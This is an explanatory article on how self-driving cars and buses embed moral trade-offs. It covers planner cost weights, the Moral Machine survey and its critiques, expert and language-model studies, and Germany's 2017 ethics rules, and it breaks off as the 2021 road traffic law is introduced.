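# Moral decision rules for self-driving buses and cars

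## How a self-driving vehicle decides, and where moral choices enter

A self-driving vehicle is a car, bus or lorry that an automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) defines that system as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task, on a sustained basis, within set operating conditions. A moving vehicle always puts somebody at some risk, so the instructions that control it also determine how much danger passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles face. Any instruction, limit or weighting that does this is a decision rule. Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral considerations into such rules.

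Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was already using 3,000 vehicles to give more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to its *Advice, Not Control* (2026).

SAE International's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task, including avoiding crashes. A Level 3 system still needs a person ready to take over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a system for slow motorway traffic that alerts the driver to take over when the traffic clears or a snowstorm arrives. A Level 4 system, such as the one in Waymo's taxis, does all the driving inside a limited domain, such as certain streets in certain weather, without relying on a person to take over.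 When it cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state.

### From sensors to steering

For about twenty years, engineers built driving software as a chain of separate modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) gather raw readings. A localisation module matches the readings against a map to work out where the vehicle is. The perception module detects nearby objects, classifies them, for example as pedestrians or parked cars, and estimates the position and speed of each. The prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. The motion planner compares possible paths and picks one, and the control module turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

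Most of the explicit moral content sits in the planner. A common design scores each path with a cost function and takes the path with the lowest score. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, begin with a cost function that has no ethics in it at all:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the vehicle's distance from its ideal line at moment i, δ is the steering angle and J is the total cost. An engineer chooses the weights C₁ and C₂. A larger C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the vehicle stray slightly more from its line. If the engineer adds a term for the risk to a pedestrian, with its own weight, the weights also set the trade-off between the pedestrian's safety and the passengers' comfort.

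Gerdes and Thornton liken this to consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, and they doubt that it is enough on its own. Weighting a collision a million times as heavily as a jerk of the wheel can cause mathematical problems and produce extreme commands. It also obscures a simple order of priority. They therefore add hard constraints, which no path may break however good its score, and compare these to moral duties.

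Hard constraints can also cause problems. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks a car's lane on a two-lane road. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and remains behind the obstacle, creating a bigger obstruction for the traffic behind. If they are soft constraints, which the planner may break for a large penalty, the car goes round the obstacle. It crosses the centre line in a passing zone when nothing is coming, or uses the shoulder if the other lane is too hazardous.

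One proposed ranking for collisions has the vehicle avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. The transport engineer Goodall (2016) points out in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* that this ranking can require reckless choices because it ignores probability. A car facing a likely crash with another vehicle might speed up for a 1% chance of escape, even though braking would have made the impact slower and much milder.

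Newer systems learn much of their driving from examples. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe training in two stages. A neural network first copies competent human drivers, then practises on rare situations, many of them simulated, while a reward signal favours wide safety margins, smoothness and few human interventions. The distance the system keeps from cyclists comes from what the recorded drivers did and what the reward favoured, so no engineer need specify it. Copying human drivers also copies their biases. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses that these systems keep internal structure despite the usual label, "end-to-end". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer that checks them. Even so, an outsider cannot look up a single number that shows how a learned system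 values a cyclist.

### Passing a cyclist: an invented example

One weight can do a great deal, as a small calculation shows. All the risks, delays and weights in the table below are invented. A vehicle with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. Its planner has three candidate paths: pass at once and leave a gap of 1 metre, slow a little and leave 1.5 metres, or wait for the oncoming lane to clear and leave 2 metres. Risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. Count the harm of any collision here as 1, so that risk and probability are the same number, and let the cost function be:

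cost = weight × risk to the cyclist + seconds of delay

| Gap | Risk to the cyclist | Delay | Cost at weight 100,000 | Cost at weight 1 million | Cost at weight 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 10 in a million | 0 s | **1** | 10 | 100 |
| 1.5 m | 3 in a million | 2 s | 2.3 | **5** | 32 |
| 2 m | 1 in a million | 8 s | 8.1 | 9 | **18** |

At the lowest weight, the vehicle passes at a distance of 1 metre. At the middle weight it leaves 1.5 metres, and at the highest it waits before passing at 2 metres. The weight sets how much delay the vehicle accepts to avoid injury. A weight of 1 million means accepting a million seconds of delay, about twelve days spread over many trips, to prevent one collision.

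Governments publish exchange rates of this sort. Goodall cites US Department of Transportation guidance from 2015 that valued a prevented death at $9.4 million and an hour of travel time at $13.30 per person, which makes one death equal to roughly 700,000 hours. If one in a hundred of the invented collisions killed the cyclist, those values would give a weight of about 25 million, and the vehicle would wait. With fifty passengers on board, each second of delay would cost fifty times as much, so the effective weight would drop to about 500,000 and the vehicle would pass at 1.5 metres, even though nothing about the cyclist had changed.

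A hard constraint of 1.5 metres would rule out the closest pass at every weight, but on a road too narrow for that gap, the vehicle would have to follow the cyclist, perhaps for kilometres. The table also leaves out people in the oncoming lane, whom the vehicle puts at risk when it protects the cyclist by swinging wide without waiting.

### Choices before and after the planner

The planner relies on probabilistic estimates from the perception system. Goodall imagines a vehicle that estimates a 90% probability that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead and a 70% probability that she will run into the road. Someone has to set the confidence level at which the vehicle brakes. A low threshold produces false positives, such as emergency braking for a danger that isn't there, which put people inside the vehicle and close behind it at risk. With a high threshold, the vehicle will fail to react to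 some real pedestrians. *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* (Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione, 2021) also treats a manufacturer's choice of a cheap sensor as an ethical decision when a more expensive one would improve the vehicle's decisions.

When the system fails or reaches the limits of its operating conditions, it performs a fallback manoeuvre. The EU regulation requires a stop "in the safest possible place", with braking that aims to stay at or below 4 metres per second squared (m/s²) unless the failure is severe. Goodall points out that a complete stop is often unsafe on a fast road, so whoever writes the fallback has to judge when stopping is worse than driving on.

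With remote assistance, people make part of that judgement. Waymo's remote staff advise the vehicles but do not steer them, and only a US-based response team could move a stopped one, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). About 70 agents were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. Staffing levels help determine how long a vehicle that needs help sits in the road. The agents' location may also affect the wait. The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Assistance Investigation Report* criticises Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, partly because distance raises the risk of communication delays. Waymo has disputed how much distance matters.

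The choice of where and when to operate comes before any of this. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the operating conditions, including rain, fog, light, time of day and type of road. A company that keeps its vehicles off the road in heavy rain avoids a hazard that its sensors may handle badly, but its passengers must then find another way home.

### What is different about a bus

Many bus passengers stand, and those who sit often have no belt, so a bus can injure its own passengers by braking to save someone outside. To account for this, the EU regulation requires vehicles for standing or unrestrained passengers to keep their combined horizontal acceleration, which includes braking, to 2.4 m/s² where no specific traffic rule applies, although an emergency may justify more. From 50 km/h, a vehicle braking steadily at that limit takes about 40 metres to stop, compared with 24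 metres at 4 m/s².

A fixed route lets the operator study every crossing and stop in advance and set speeds for each, but it leaves the bus little freedom to go another way when something blocks the road. The operator is often a public body that answers to the people who walk and cycle along the route as well as to those on board.

### The principles behind the rules

Arguments about weights and limits draw on a few moral principles. The principle of least total harm is to choose the movement with the smallest expected total injury, whoever suffers it. Goodall shows that this can lead a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists to always pick the one wearing a helmet. On a view based on duties and rights, some acts are wrong even if they reduce total harm, such as steering into a bystander on the pavement to save two people in the road.

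Priority to the worst-off gives extra weight to whoever stands to suffer most. In traffic, that is usually a vulnerable road user, meaning someone without a vehicle body around them. Equal treatment rules out valuing one person above another because of age or sex, and a stricter version requires everyone to bear a similar share of the risk. The principle of responsibility for creating the danger puts more of the burden on whoever caused it, which might be a pedestrian who crosses against a red light or the company that put a two-tonne vehicle on the street.

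### Three ways to frame the problem

Public debate has focused on unavoidable-harm dilemmas, in which every available movement is likely to hurt someone and the vehicle must choose between victims. These are modelled on the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Schäffner (2020), in *Between Real World and Thought Experiment*, contrasts the human driver, who reacts within fractions of a second, with a crash algorithm that people design beforehand. Holstein and colleagues think this framing misdirects ethics because it assumes that outcomes are certain and that people can be told apart perfectly. Goodall shares much of that criticism but keeps the dilemmas as stress tests because they can expose a bad rule quickly.

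Another framing concerns how a vehicle distributes small risks on an uneventful journey. Goodall discusses a patent in which a car travelling between a large truck and a small car shifts towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes, and people in small cars would bear the added risk without having agreed to it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) warns that developers also have an incentive to distribute risk in favour of their own passengers.

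Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 people in Germany to slide a self-driving car sideways between two other road users. The middle position gave the lowest chance of any collision. On average, people accepted a higher chance of a collision to leave more room for the vehicle with more occupants, even when they imagined themselves riding in the self-driving car. They gave a lone cyclist marginally more space than a lone car passenger, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The survey is limited because participants had to assume that any collision would kill everyone in it, which removed the cyclist's special vulnerability, and because more than half of the original 4,104 respondents failed the control questions and dropped out.

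The everyday-conduct framing covers most of what a vehicle does, including deciding whether to overtake, how long to wait for someone hesitating at the kerb, and whether to cross a double yellow line to get past a parked van. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lists overtaking decisions and speed choices among the system's "tactical" functions. Human drivers constantly bend the rules in these situations. Gerdes and Thornton recall that Google's early cars had difficulty at four-way junctions because they waited for other drivers to come to a full stop, and that Google programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where doing so was safer.

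### Stated rules and deployed behaviour

A stated rule is a principle that a law, commission, researcher or company says vehicles should follow. Deployed behaviour is what vehicles have been recorded doing on public roads. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) quotes Nuro, a maker of driverless delivery vehicles, as saying that an unoccupied vehicle facing an unavoidable collision can put people's safety before its contents. This is a stated rule, and only crash records could show whether Nuro's vehicles follow it.

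Regulators' standards can be even broader. In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules requiring automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the legal texts, a draft regulation that the United Nations (2026) circulated to member countries, was still in its six-month objection period in early December. A vehicle could meet such a standard and still divide risk among road users in many different ways. Safety totals also leave open how risk is divided. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. That figure helps show how many people were hurt, but finding out whom the vehicles protected, and whom they put at greater risk to do so, requires examining individual incidents.

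## The Moral Machine: asking the public whom a car should spare

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 as a puzzle about killing and letting die, decades before anyone was programming driverless cars. In her original version, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five workmen and towards one. In a companion case, a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Both cases weigh one life against five, yet most people think that the driver may turn the trolley and that the surgeon must not operate. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sets out Foot's explanation. The driver will kill somebody either way, and killing one is less bad than killing five. The surgeon must choose between killing one and letting five die, and Foot held that letting five die is better.

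Other philosophers added a bystander who can pull a switch, and a footbridge from which someone could push a heavy man into the trolley's path. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, traces how such cases came to be applied to self-driving vehicles. In 1996 the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose programmers had to decide in advance whether it would ever run over pedestrians to get dying patients to hospital. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen applied the idea to driverless trains in 2009, and newspapers began applying it to cars around 2015. Foot used her pair of cases to ask why two acts with the same death toll differ morally, but most of the car versions drop this comparison and present a single crash to be judged.

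### How the experiment worked

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked the public about crashes of this kind through a website that they opened in June 2016. People came because the site went viral, not because the researchers had sampled them, and visitors could share a summary of their choices with friends. The site eventually ran in ten languages and collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

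Each visitor saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had just failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they thought preferable. Each group had one to five members drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Passengers died when the car hit a concrete barrier. The game didn't include non-fatal injuries, so it couldn't present a bus's choice between hitting a pedestrian and hurting its own passengers.

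Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other twelve covered six factors twice each: humans or pets, more people or fewer, young or old, higher or lower social status, fit or unfit, women or men. Three more factors varied at random throughout: whether a group would die if the car stayed on course or if it swerved, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible combinations.

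To separate the influence of features that varied together, the researchers used conjoint analysis. For each factor they estimated an average marginal component effect. For age, it is:

effect = P(a group survives, given that it is the younger one) − P(a group survives, given that it is the older one)

with both probabilities averaged over all the other features. Since one group in every dilemma survives and the other dies, the two probabilities add up to 1. The effect for age was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%.

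*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. The shares in the last column are calculated from them with the same arithmetic.

| Group that visitors favoured | Effect | Approximate share of dilemmas in which they spared it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| The larger group over the smaller | 0.51 | 76% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 75% |
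| People crossing legally over illegally | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Those who survive if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 53% |

The researchers called the top three preferences possible building blocks for machine ethics. Visitors split almost evenly on whether to spare passengers or people outside the vehicle, which is the question that matters most for a bus.

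The ranking depends partly on the experiment's design. Dilemmas about gender always set women against men, and dilemmas about age always set the young against their elders, which made those features easy to notice. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues mention a small batch of later dilemmas that set similar groups against each other, such as men against men, but they left these out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and gender, leave the effect of numbers unchanged, and increase the other three. The preference for the young would then fall to about 0.25 and the preference for humans over pets to 0.29, both below the preference for people crossing legally, which would be at least 0.35.

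### Countries, and the people who were missing

The researchers computed the nine effects separately for each of 130 countries with at least 100 visitors, then used a clustering algorithm to group the countries with the most similar profiles, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

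Visitors from the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Those from the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people who cross legally were about equally strong in all three clusters. The comparison uses standardised scores, which measure each country's distance from the average relative to the spread among countries, so a large gap in scores can reflect a small difference in how people chose.

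Some preferences varied with national conditions. Visitors from more individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving the larger group. Those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries made a bigger distinction between rich and poor. The researchers presented these as correlations and did not try to establish causes. Personal characteristics mattered less; among the 492,921 visitors who filled in an optional questionnaire, none of age, sex, income, education, politics or religion reversed any preference.

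About 70% of participants were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Few were older people, whom participants spared less often than the young. The researchers checked the American answers by reweighting them to match census figures for age, sex, income and education. The strongest effects hardly changed, but the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. That preference was already weak, and it is the one most relevant to real traffic. Reweighting also assumes that, say, a 70-year-old woman who played the game thinks like one who never heard of it, and the researchers did it only for the United States.

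### From a preference to a rule

Awad and colleagues argued that even if ethicists agreed on how a car should resolve dilemmas, their work would be "useless" if citizens disagreed and refused the cars. They did not claim that popularity makes a rule right, and they asked policymakers to know public opinion without necessarily following it. They also acknowledged that the public's preference for sparing the young conflicts with Germany's ban on distinctions by personal characteristics. Their argument still assumes that people's choices in a game predict what they will accept on the road.

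Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the game had created some of the preferences it recorded, because players could never choose to treat two groups alike. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. About half had to choose which of two types of person the car would kill, while the rest could also choose to treat both equally. This third option did not mention killing, so people might have assumed that everyone would survive. In a second study with 843 Americans, the researchers reworded it to make clear that the car would still decide whom to kill but would ignore personal features. Paulo and colleagues give several of the figures in this table.

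| Choice | Forced to choose: share who saved the favoured group | Share who chose equal treatment, first wording | Share who chose equal treatment, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% saved women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% saved children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% saved more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The forced-choice column reproduces the Moral Machine's results with a better sample, so the 2018 findings were not just a result of who visited the website. With a third option available, the preference for women nearly vanished and the preference for children became a minority view, while 81.6% still wanted to save the larger group under the second wording. Among the personal features, crossing legally was the exception, as 53.1% chose to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans to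 choose between two cars that could be allowed on the road. Almost 90% picked the car that took account of factors such as how many people would die over the one that also considered age, sex and status.

The Moral Machine team replied with previously unpublished data. After a session, visitors could correct the site's estimate of their preferences by moving a slider for each factor. Setting a slider to the midpoint meant that the factor should not count. More than 99% of the 585,531 people who saw the sliders moved at least one. Many people moved the sliders for the weaker factors to the middle, but the preferences for sparing humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding remained strong.

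Paulo and colleagues doubt that the two methods measure the same thing. Each slider started near the position implied by the visitor's earlier choices, and people dislike contradicting themselves. They also find a problem with the other method, because "equally" has at least two meanings. It could mean that the car ignores who people are and stays on course, or that it picks a victim at random. A random pick between a large group and a small one would kill the larger group half the time, which hardly anyone wants. The age result therefore remains unsettled, but it clearly depends far more on how the question is asked than the result for numbers does.

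A deeper problem with the inference appears if we imagine, as Bigman and Gray do, a Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. Their choices might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must already be using some standard other than people's choices to decide which preferences may count, and the same standard then applies to age and status. The ethicist John Harris, whose criticism Nyholm summarises, objects that decisions about life and death should come from slow legal and moral deliberation, not from gut reactions to cartoons.

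Answers also depend on where people imagine themselves. In the experiments in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021), participants judged a crash as the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those judging as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those judging as passengers were the least willing. Willingness rose in every group as the number of pedestrians grew, but the gap between passengers and pedestrians never closed completely. Moral Machine visitors judged as outside observers, a position that only bystanders occupy in a real crash.

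The 2018 figures describe opinion before driverless taxis were common in any city, and the researchers expected that views could shift once real people had died. Later studies have supported the finding that people prefer to save more lives, but have weakened the claim that they prefer to spare the young. There is now little reason to think that people want cars to consider sex, fitness or status.

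### Certain deaths and rare cases

Every outcome in the Moral Machine was certain, and the car could always distinguish a doctor from an executive. Awad and colleagues conceded that both assumptions are technologically unrealistic. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had gone further in 2016, arguing that reasoning about risk is a different kind of activity from reasoning about known outcomes.

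Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk, in which the car should choose the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

Each ωᵢ is a way the situation might be, cr is the probability the car assigns to it, and u is the moral value of xᵢ, the outcome the action would have in that situation. If a bus estimates a 70% chance that a pedestrian will step out, that estimate is part of cr, while u covers how bad it would be to hit her compared with throwing a standing passenger to the floor. Trolley cases concern only u, which a car needs whether or not the outcomes are certain.

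This is a good defence of thinking about imaginary cases, but a much weaker defence of the survey. An effect of 0.49 measures how many visitors chose the young, not how much more they valued a young life. If three-quarters of people spare a child over an older person, it doesn't follow that a planner should count the child's death as three times as bad, yet the formula requires a number for how much worse one death is than another.

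The other standard complaint is that such crashes hardly ever happen. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that they may be close to impossible, because a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, and one going too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose. Defenders offer counterexamples, such as a bus that swerves into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge, leaving the car to hit either the bus or the side of the bridge.

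Keeling argues that trolley cases would be relevant even if no car ever met one. An artificial case can isolate a feature that matters morally in messier situations, much as the ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases, even though it assumes particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. Keeling uses one such case to test the claim that only total harm matters. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving them. If the claim were true, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, and concludes that it matters whether a vehicle does harm or merely allows it.

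Real collisions also have features that trolley cases leave out, such as who caused the danger or a manufacturer's special duty to its passengers. Keeling replies that leaving out some relevant features does not make the others irrelevant. That is true, but a set of cases that all leave out relevant features cannot yield a complete rule.

Keeling defends a particular use of the cases, in which someone compares them, proposes a principle and looks for a counterexample. The Moral Machine collected people's verdicts but not their reasons. A visitor who always let the car go straight on might have been following a principle about killing, or clicking through quickly.

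Nyholm defends the comparison on broader grounds. He says it can help directly, by raising questions that real crashes also raise, or indirectly, because working out how real crashes differ from trolley cases clarifies what matters in real crashes. He favours combining several methods in ethics and thinks it "almost impossible" for the comparison not to be useful. The indirect benefit is real, since much of the case for studying risk and responsibility grew out of complaints about trolley cases. But this is a weak standard, because the comparison counts as useful even when it fails, and it gives no reason to prefer trolley cases to studying braking or overtaking directly.

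### Ordinary driving

North Carolina State University's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* describes a 2025 study by researchers at the university, with Michael Pflanzer as lead author. The researchers observe that accidents often result from small decisions, such as going five miles an hour over the limit or rolling through a stop sign. Under their agent-deed-consequence model, people judge an act by the person's character or intentions, what the person does, and what results. The team gave short traffic stories to 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy and asked how acceptable the driver's behaviour was.

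Good character, obedience to the rules and a good outcome each made an act more acceptable. The philosophers' own leanings, whether towards duties, results or virtues, made no detectable difference to how they weighed these three components. Veljko Dubljević, the study's corresponding author, concluded that the findings could be generalised and that the technique had great potential for training AI.

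*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), the group's follow-up, gives reason for caution. In the study, 457 professional ethicists judged similar stories, with about half reading them and half watching computer-generated clips. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school and meets a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor crash. The ethicists rated acceptability from 1 to 10.

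| Average rating | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good / bad character | 5.01 / 3.95 | 5.97 / 2.25 |
| Obeyed / broke a traffic rule | 3.79 / 5.17 | 4.94 / 3.28 |
| No collision / collision | 5.47 / 3.50 | 4.18 / 4.05 |

People who watched the clips preferred drivers who obeyed the rule, while people who read the text preferred drivers who broke it. The readers' preference contradicts the 2025 result. Collisions affected readers' judgments considerably but had little effect on viewers' judgments. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor or justified, but they cannot confirm this from the study's design. Ethicists of different schools again gave similar ratings. In a second study, 146 students watched clips on a 360-degree screen. Across both studies, the driver's character had the most consistent influence.

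That makes the results hard to use for programming a vehicle. A motion planner can represent a traffic rule or a collision, but it has nothing that corresponds to being an abusive parent. The researchers propose using driving style, such as how sharply a vehicle accelerates or brakes, as a stand-in for character. Neither study asked participants to judge a self-driving vehicle.

### Asking the people who build the vehicles

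For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 experts. Of these, 33 had worked directly on developing autonomous vehicles, ten came from related fields such as traffic control, and three worked for regulators. Each expert heard two stories. In the first, a vehicle rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians in the road. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the vehicle, which can either crash and kill its occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then varied details, adding people, altering ages or putting someone on the wrong side of the road, to see what would change the expert's mind.

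Thirteen experts kept their view in both stories and eight changed it in both. Six changed it only for the bend and two only for the boulder, while eleven wavered without settling on a new answer. The other six avoided the question. One of them objected that a car has more than two options and should distribute risk according to several principles.

Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives, some for practical reasons. One argued for steering towards a single person because a group's movements are harder to predict. Ten put the rules of the road first, and one of these warned that a car allowed to leave its lane in special circumstances would need an endless list of exceptions. Ten cited responsibility. In the boulder story, eight refused to let the car hit the pedestrian whatever the interviewer changed, because the occupant had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian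 had not. One applied this argument even to children on board, because their parents had accepted the risk for them. The argument is weaker for a public bus, since some of its passengers have no other way to travel.

Five experts would have considered whether the victims were good people. Three insisted on protecting the occupants, and one of them said that several companies took the same position. Milford and colleagues varied their follow-up questions from person to person, so the counts show which reasons came up but cannot be used to rank them. Nearly all the experts worked in Western countries.

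### Asking language models

Some engineers have experimented with letting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make driving decisions. Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, gave five such models a version of the Moral Machine's choice between passengers and pedestrians. They varied the size of each group (two, four or six), its share of young people and of women, its risk of death, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each model answered all 13,122 resulting scenarios.

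Mistral-Large and GPT-4o Mini saved the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did so almost every time. Only GPT-4's choices varied enough for a regression analysis. It was more likely to save the passengers when their risk of death was higher, when there were more of them, and when more of them were young or female. Human visitors to the Moral Machine spared pedestrians only about 55% of the time.

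Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a tendency to minimise overall harm, but their data do not support that for the two models that always saved the pedestrians. Pedestrians faced a 40% to 80% risk of death and passengers 20% to 60%, so saving the pedestrians usually did save more lives. But multiplying each group's size by its risk, as the researchers do, shows that saving the passengers would be expected to save more lives in 3,078 of the scenarios, or 23%.

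According to the paper's account of GPT-4's decision tree, the model was more likely to choose to hit pedestrians who were crossing legally. This is hard to believe, and it more likely reflects a mislabelled variable than a real preference. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may choose differently. All five answered written questions about a crash, with the victims' ages and chances of death given in advance.

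## Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents and the laws that followed

In 2016, while the Moral Machine was collecting the public's choices, Germany's transport minister put similar questions to a committee of 14 chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other members included philosophers, lawyers and engineers, an auxiliary bishop, the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations, a member of Daimler's management board and Volkswagen's head of research. The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) sets out 20 rules. In August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to implement them, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

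Only a few of the rules deal with crashes in which someone is bound to be hurt. Rule 2 allows automated vehicles to be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Under Rule 5, designers should keep dilemmas from arising by limiting vehicles to manageable roads, improving sensors and brakes, and making vehicles warn people in danger and drive defensively, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

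### Life before property, and the limits of programming

Under Rule 7, a vehicle must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew that some property damage could cause wider harm, such as an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a whole city. To minimise injuries, a vehicle would have to predict such consequences, which no vehicle could do in 2017. The commission adopted the simple ranking anyway, because engineers could build it and it would probably prevent the most harm in ordinary cases. The rule applies to buses less often than it might seem, because driving into a parked van to spare a cyclist could make passengers fall and injure them.

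Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The commission thought that these choices depend too much on the particular situation, including people's unpredictable behaviour, to be standardised or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. Its argument draws partly on German criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find the driver not culpable. The court judges afterwards, knowing the circumstances, whereas a programmer would have to decide in advance and in general terms when such a killing is excusable.

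The commission also worried about handing such decisions to somebody else. It imagined a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or to risk killing the children. If software makes the choice, even correctly, a stranger has decided whether the occupant dies. This argument is weaker for a bus, because the passengers were never driving.

If a vehicle's makers follow Rule 8 and write no instruction for dilemmas, the vehicle will probably brake in its lane and hit whoever is there. That default determines who gets hurt, just as a deliberate rule would. The commission's main practical suggestion was an independent public agency to study accidents and collect the lessons.

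### Counting victims

Rule 9 sets the most specific limits. It strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the rule. People who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

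The ban on offsetting follows a 2006 Constitutional Court judgment on the Aviation Security Act, which had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. The commission thought that programming a vehicle in advance could be different, since nobody yet knows who the victims will be. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. On this reasoning, a program that minimised casualties would be acceptable if it reduced every road user's risk equally.

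An invented case shows why that condition matters. A vehicle must hit either one person or a group of five, and each of the six was equally likely to be the one standing alone. Each person's chance of death is 1 in 6 if the vehicle always spares the group and 5 in 6 if it always spares the lone person, so all six are safer if it spares the group. But if one of them always walks to work and the other five always ride the bus together, sparing the group puts the entire risk on the walker. In real traffic, many people usually travel alone and others usually travel in company, so it is hard to see how a program that always spares the larger group could benefit them all equally.

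The commission thought it reasonable to require the action that results in the fewest deaths when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many can survive. Its members could not fully agree on this and recommended further study.

The rules also left unclear who counts as uninvolved. Someone sitting on a café terrace is clearly uninvolved, but a pedestrian crossing the road is taking part in traffic, although she endangers almost nobody. Bus passengers benefit from a journey that puts others at risk but have no control over how the bus drives. The commission held that users of a vehicle have no general duty to give up their own lives for others, but that they may not save themselves by sacrificing someone uninvolved.

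### What became law in 2021

In March 2021 the government sent parliament a bill on driverless vehicles, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It added a new section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that:

- (a) aims to avoid and reduce harm;
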